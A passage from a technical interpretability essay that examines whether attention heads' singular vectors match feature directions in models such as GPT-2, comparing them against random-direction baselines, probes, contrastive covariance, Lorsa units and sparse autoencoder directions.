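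A random direction can also produce consistent examples, and these can lead to an accurate description of a strong feature that the direction barely matches. If a model has 24,576 features in random directions, a random vector in 768 dimensions will have a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest feature. In the earlier calculation, a feature of strength 10 would add 1.5 along this vector, too little to stand out. A feature of strength 20 would add 3, enough to fill the top 40 examples if the other nearby features are weaker.

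A singular vector can seem interpretable even if the network was never trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Activations in an untrained transformer still depend on the token, so the top examples for a vector may all be the same word, and "the word 'river'" would be a correct description.

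The most useful control would be to run rotated singular vectors through the same pipeline. We would rotate a head's left singular vectors among themselves, pair each new vector with its best partner on the key side, and keep the texts, the two language models and the pass mark unchanged. If singular vectors match features, the rotated vectors should be harder to describe, because they are mixtures of singular vectors. For example, if 63% of singular vectors passed, a pass would favour alignment by about 3 to 1 if 20% of rotated vectors also passed, but by only 1.15 to 1 if 55% did.

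The ACC++ evaluation uses random passages as its control, but not random or rotated directions. Gentile and colleagues used random choices to check their edits, but not their descriptions. Millidge and Black came closer to a random-direction control by projecting the singular vectors of random matrices onto GPT-2's vocabulary. They found no semantic structure, which suggests that random directions rarely give coherent word lists. But they gave no rate for random matrices to compare with their 70 to 80%, and the result doesn't apply to activating contexts, where a single strong feature can supply all the examples.

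In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) compared random directions with singular vectors of Gemma-2 2B's weight matrices and of blocks of columns within them. They measured the share of a layer's output that lies along each direction. In one attention layer, the average share was about 38 percentage points higher for the block singular vectors than for random directions, and about 10 points higher for the whole-matrix singular vectors than for random directions. A direction common to all tokens would also score well, and Manvi and Tajreen caution that the measure doesn't capture human meaning.

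## Comparing singular vectors with directions found in other ways

If a singular vector's top examples are mostly first names, we can find a direction for first names by another method, such as a probe or an SAE, and calculate the cosine between the two. Even if that direction is close to the feature's, the angle between the singular vector and the feature could still fall in a wide range, as the limits on the cosine showed. The comparison is still useful because it depends only on the vectors' directions, while the tests of sparsity, removal and descriptions depend only weakly on a vector's exact direction.

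We choose the feature, the head and the side (query or key) in advance, and find the direction without using the head's weights. Then we calculate its absolute cosine with each of the head's singular vectors on that side and compare the largest with a chance baseline from random directions. If the direction estimates the feature itself rather than a read direction, we first anti-whiten both the singular vectors and the random directions.

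### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Since we keep only the best match, we need the distribution of the extremes. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives it for large sets of random vectors, but a simple approximation is good enough here. The cosines are nearly normally distributed, so the best of n is close to the value that a single cosine exceeds with probability 1/n. GPT-2 small has 18,432 singular vectors, counting both left and right ones, so the best match should be just over four standard deviations from zero.

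| Comparison | Typical best cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| One direction with one singular vector | 0.04 |
| One direction with 64 singular vectors of one head | 0.1 |
| One direction with all 18,432 singular vectors | 0.15 |
| 24,576 SAE directions with all 18,432 singular vectors | 0.22 |
| One direction inside the 64-dimensional subspace that a head reads, with that head's 64 singular vectors | 0.32 |

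The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provide a check on the third row. They use 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and each direction's highest cosine with any other averaged about 0.15. If several heads have nearly identical singular vectors, as Franco and colleagues report, GPT-2 has fewer than 18,432 distinct directions, so the chance value is slightly lower.

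If a direction is unrelated to all 18,432 vectors, its highest cosine with any of them will exceed 0.18 only about 1% of the time. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be very strong evidence that a direction and a vector are related, but the two would still be 73° apart, which is too far to count as a match.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to alignment. Suppose the feature direction lies entirely in the subspace a head reads, but the singular vectors are oriented at random within that subspace. The best match is then typically 0.32, far above 0.15, even though other randomly oriented perpendicular axes in the subspace would typically match just as well. To test whether the singular vectors match the direction better than such axes, we can rotate them randomly within the subspace and count how often the rotated vectors match at least as well.

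Directions that many activations share raise the cosine expected by chance even further. If a singular vector and a probe both have a cosine of 0.5 with one of these shared directions and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.25. A fairer baseline uses random directions that vary in the same way as the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated some of their random directions this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They estimated the covariance of activations from 100,000 tokens and sampled from a normal distribution with that covariance. Directions that the same method finds for unrelated features are another good control, because they share the method's biases.

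### Directions stored in the weights

The input to GPT-2 small's first layer is the sum of two vectors that we can read from the weights, one of 50,257 token embeddings and one of 1,024 position embeddings. We therefore don't have to estimate anything from activations for heads in that layer. For example, we could take a head that attends to first names, subtract the average embedding of other capitalised words from the average embedding of first names, and compare the result with the head's singular vectors.

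Even here, we know the vectors better than the features. The embedding of "Mary" is presumably a sum of directions for "first name", "female" and the word's spelling, but the weights contain only the sum. Averaging the embeddings of many names removes what is particular to each name, but leaves the "first name" direction mixed with anything else that names have in common.

A result from the first layer would only partly apply to later layers. Later layers add to the embedding without replacing it, so a head in layer 9 can still read it unless some component has cancelled it. But no embedding contains "this name has already occurred" or the position signal that GPT-2's name movers use, because the model has to compute these from the context. Failing to find a match in the first layer wouldn't rule one out in later layers, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the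 next token. This leaves its embeddings less free to align with a head's singular vectors than features that only a few heads use.

The rows of the unembedding matrix are the other known directions. In GPT-2 they are the same as the token embeddings, but Pythia has a separate unembedding matrix. Each row is the direction that determines how strongly the model predicts a particular token, so it makes sense to compare the rows with the singular vectors along which heads write. Vocabulary projection already makes this comparison, but it uses dot products where we would use cosines.

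### Planted features

Researchers can also choose the features and train a head to use them, as Franco and colleagues did when they froze the features of their toy model. The feature directions are also known in the heads that Lee and colleagues trained to match two hidden variables between query and key, so one could calculate the cosines between those directions and the singular vectors.

Lee and colleagues used these heads to test their method for finding a feature's subspace. As long as the head had enough dimensions, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable. Exchanging the recovered components of two keys moved all the attention from one key to the other, while exchanging random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. But because the components of each variable were equally important, we would expect their singular values to be nearly equal. The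 singular vectors could then span the right subspace without any of them matching an individual component.

Researchers can also compile a program directly into transformer weights, which fixes every feature direction by construction. Suppose a compiled head compares numbers from 1 to 10, each with its own perpendicular direction, and should attend whenever the key's number is no larger than the query's. Its QK matrix has a 1 for every query-key pair that meets this condition and a 0 for the rest. The singular vectors of this matrix are waves that spread over all ten numbers, and none has a cosine above 0.44 with any number's direction. A search for singular vectors that match individual features would therefore fail, even though the head works perfectly and we know its features exactly.

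Compiled heads are useful for checking whether a test gives the right result, but they can't show whether training aligns singular vectors with features, because their weights come from a compiler.

### The directions in which activations vary most

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices in real models with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each singular vector, they recorded its best cosine with any eigenvector. They also compared the singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large random matrix, to see where training had changed them.

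In one MLP matrix of BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions, the singular vectors whose values fell outside the law had best cosines above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, the query, key and value matrices also had unusually large singular values whose vectors overlapped strongly with the eigenvectors. The attention-output matrices had singular values within the law and no notable overlap. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that removing the singular values outside the law harms a model's predictions far more than removing those inside it.

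This rules out that the singular vectors of trained weights are unrelated to the activations, but it is much weaker evidence that they match features. The query matrices in the study combine all the heads of a layer, so their singular vectors aren't those of any one head's QK matrix. Also, an eigenvector of the activation covariance isn't the same thing as a feature direction. The earlier example had a head with two query features, x₁ and x₂, that were 60° apart, and its singular vectors lay along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the two features are independent and equally variable, these are also the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. The overlap is then 1 for both singular vectors, but their cosines with the features are only 0.87 and 0.5.

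Training can also produce the overlap for reasons unrelated to features. Each update to a weight matrix W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an input activation and δ an error signal, so the matrix becomes more sensitive to directions in which activations are large, whatever task it is being trained for. Staats and colleagues followed one layer of Pythia through training and found no overlap at the start but some in every type of matrix after only 1,000 updates, which fits this explanation. The overlap later faded in the attention-output matrix but grew considerably in the query, key and value matrices. This later growth is harder to attribute to the size of the activations alone, so it would be the better place to look for features.

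### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

The method that Lee and colleagues tested on planted features, contrastive covariance, can also find directions for a chosen feature in a trained model. It takes a head's query vectors q = W_Q r and key vectors k = W_K s and calculates

ΔC = E[qkᵀ | feature matches] − E[qkᵀ | feature doesn't match],

where E is an average over prompts that hold everything else as constant as possible. The singular vectors of ΔC span the feature's subspace among the queries and keys. Lee and colleagues take its dimension to be the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares.

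When applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the method found one dimension for each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, in heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In other heads, which find the box that contains an object, the object's place in the order took up two or three dimensions and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping these components between keys moved much of the attention, while swapping components in random subspaces of the same size moved far less.

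If these dimensions are right, one singular vector could match "fruit", but we would have to compare subspaces to match an object's identity. The result for categories may partly reflect the method, however. When every prompt asks for fruit, the queries are all close to their average, q̄, so ΔC is approximately q̄ times the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. This matrix has rank 1 even if fruits occupy several dimensions among the keys. Its query direction is q̄, which includes whatever all queries have in common because the method doesn't subtract the overall mean. A singular vector along a cone direction could therefore match it well.

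To compare the singular vectors with the direction from ΔC, we first map them into query space. A feature direction w contributes W_Q w to the query vector, so we use W_Q u_k. With rotary encoding, both directions need the same rotation. Llama's heads have 128 dimensions, and the best of 128 random directions would reach a cosine similarity of about 0.25. We also need rotated singular vectors as a control, because the queries and keys have already passed through the weights being decomposed. Any direction that W_Q strongly amplifies will therefore be prominent in both ΔC and the singular vectors.

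### Attention units that cross head boundaries

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a head is the right unit to decompose. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* avoids this assumption with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces each attention layer with thousands of small units trained to reproduce the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, and only 64 are active on each token. Each unit reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction.

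About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One of these units responds to repeated phrases that continue with "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. If two heads each detect half of such a unit's query feature, along perpendicular directions, each head's singular vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with the feature. Searching one head at a time would then find only two mediocre matches.

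Lorsa doesn't provide a single query direction and key direction for each unit, which we would need to test QK singular vectors. Groups of 64 units share a QK matrix with the same dimension as an original head's, because reconstruction became significantly worse with fewer dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* suggests that where a unit attends may depend on several dimensions. ACC++ usually found signals along one singular vector, but the two findings could both be right. With only one term, σuvᵀ, a unit gives every key the same score whenever the query has no component along u. It may need more dimensions to attend somewhere harmless, such as the first token, when its feature is absent. ACC++ covers only cases where a head is attending, so one dimension can be enough there.

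The directions that Lorsa units read and write are easier to use, but they correspond to the singular vectors of OV matrices, so a comparison with them tests a different claim.

### Whether an SAE direction can serve as a yardstick

SAEs provide the most directions to compare with, so it matters how often those directions are right. Researchers can measure this on synthetic activations, which they build from directions they choose.

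Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any SAE direction. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in fixing the number of active features for every activation rather than the average over a batch. When some features were much more common than others, as in language models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

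Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee correct directions, and neither do good scores on other common measures of quality. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2 2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on two of the six standard benchmarks can get worse as an SAE trains for longer.

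The data in *SynthSAEBench* are more realistic, with correlated features and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. No SAE recovered all the features. The best SAE design had an F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. F1 is high when a feature is detected in most of the cases where it is present and few others. If we can label a feature, a probe is likely to detect it more reliably than an SAE, although the probe's weights are a read direction.

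A feature of the model should also reappear when we train the SAE again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs differ substantially when only their random starting values change. The average cosine between matched directions fell as the SAEs got larger and rose with longer training.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations from Gemma-2 2B and matched the features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, used to add it to the reconstructed activation. A feature has a consistent counterpart if matching by encoder and matching by decoder pair it with the same feature. It counts as shared if the cosine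 similarities between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions also both exceed 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same criterion.

| Activations | BatchTopK: consistent counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: consistent counterpart | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
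| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Fewer than half of the features were shared even with 50 million activations, when reconstruction was already close to that of the larger SAE. The overlap figures may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the matched feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from unrelated random values, so some of the agreement may come from a common starting point.

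The criterion for a shared feature is also lenient for our purpose. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, so at least one is 23° or more from the true feature. If we use an SAE direction as a reference, we should train several SAEs from different random seeds and keep only features that recur with much higher cosines. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that features that don't recur individually still cluster in reproducible subspaces. We could compare those subspaces with groups of singular vectors.

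### What agreement and disagreement show

When two methods agree far more closely than chance would explain, their directions must have a common cause, which may be the feature itself. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two SAEs with each other and with known features. Directions that agreed better across the SAEs also tended to be closer to a true feature. The correlation was 0.625, so agreement accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that closeness.

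The other possible explanation is a bias that affects both methods. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE that could use only 5 features at a time on data with an average of 11. The SAE learned mixtures of correlated features, which had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. Training therefore pushes every SAE with this setting away from the true directions and towards similar mixtures, so agreement among several of them would not show that the directions they found are correct.

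Singular vectors come from weights and SAE directions come from activations, but their errors can be related because the weights were trained on the same activations. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" have perpendicular directions and a head should attend to either one. Its singular vector then lies halfway between them. An SAE that is too sparse may merge the two features because they often occur together, and its direction would also lie halfway between them. The cosine between the singular vector and the SAE direction would then be 1, but each would have a cosine of 0.71 with either feature.

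We can make shared errors less likely by choosing a method with different weaknesses. If we compute a difference of means from prompts that mention December without Christmas and Christmas without December, it won't inherit the correlation between the two in ordinary text. Token embeddings avoid the errors of estimating directions from activations, but they only cover what the first layer can read. A probe is a poor choice for testing whether a singular vector is tilted away from its feature, because the probe is likely to be tilted in the same way. Contrastive covariance may also share errors with the singular vector, because both depend on the head's weights.

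Disagreement is harder to interpret, because most features are of no interest to any given head. If an SAE direction w matches none of a head's singular vectors, we should first find out whether the head responds to it at all. Adding w to a query changes the scores of the keys according to

Ωᵀw = σ₁(u₁ᵀw)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀw)v₂ + …

If this vector is short, the head hardly uses the direction, so the poor match is not evidence against alignment. If it is long but divided among several terms, either the singular vectors split one feature or the SAE has merged several features.

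Suppose the SAE's direction w lies halfway between the singular vectors u₁ and u₂. Activations on ordinary text can help to decide whether the head's decomposition has split one feature or the SAE has merged two. If w is a single feature, it will change an activation's components along u₁ and u₂ equally each time it appears. If u₁ and u₂ are separate features, some tokens will have a large component along one and almost none along the other.
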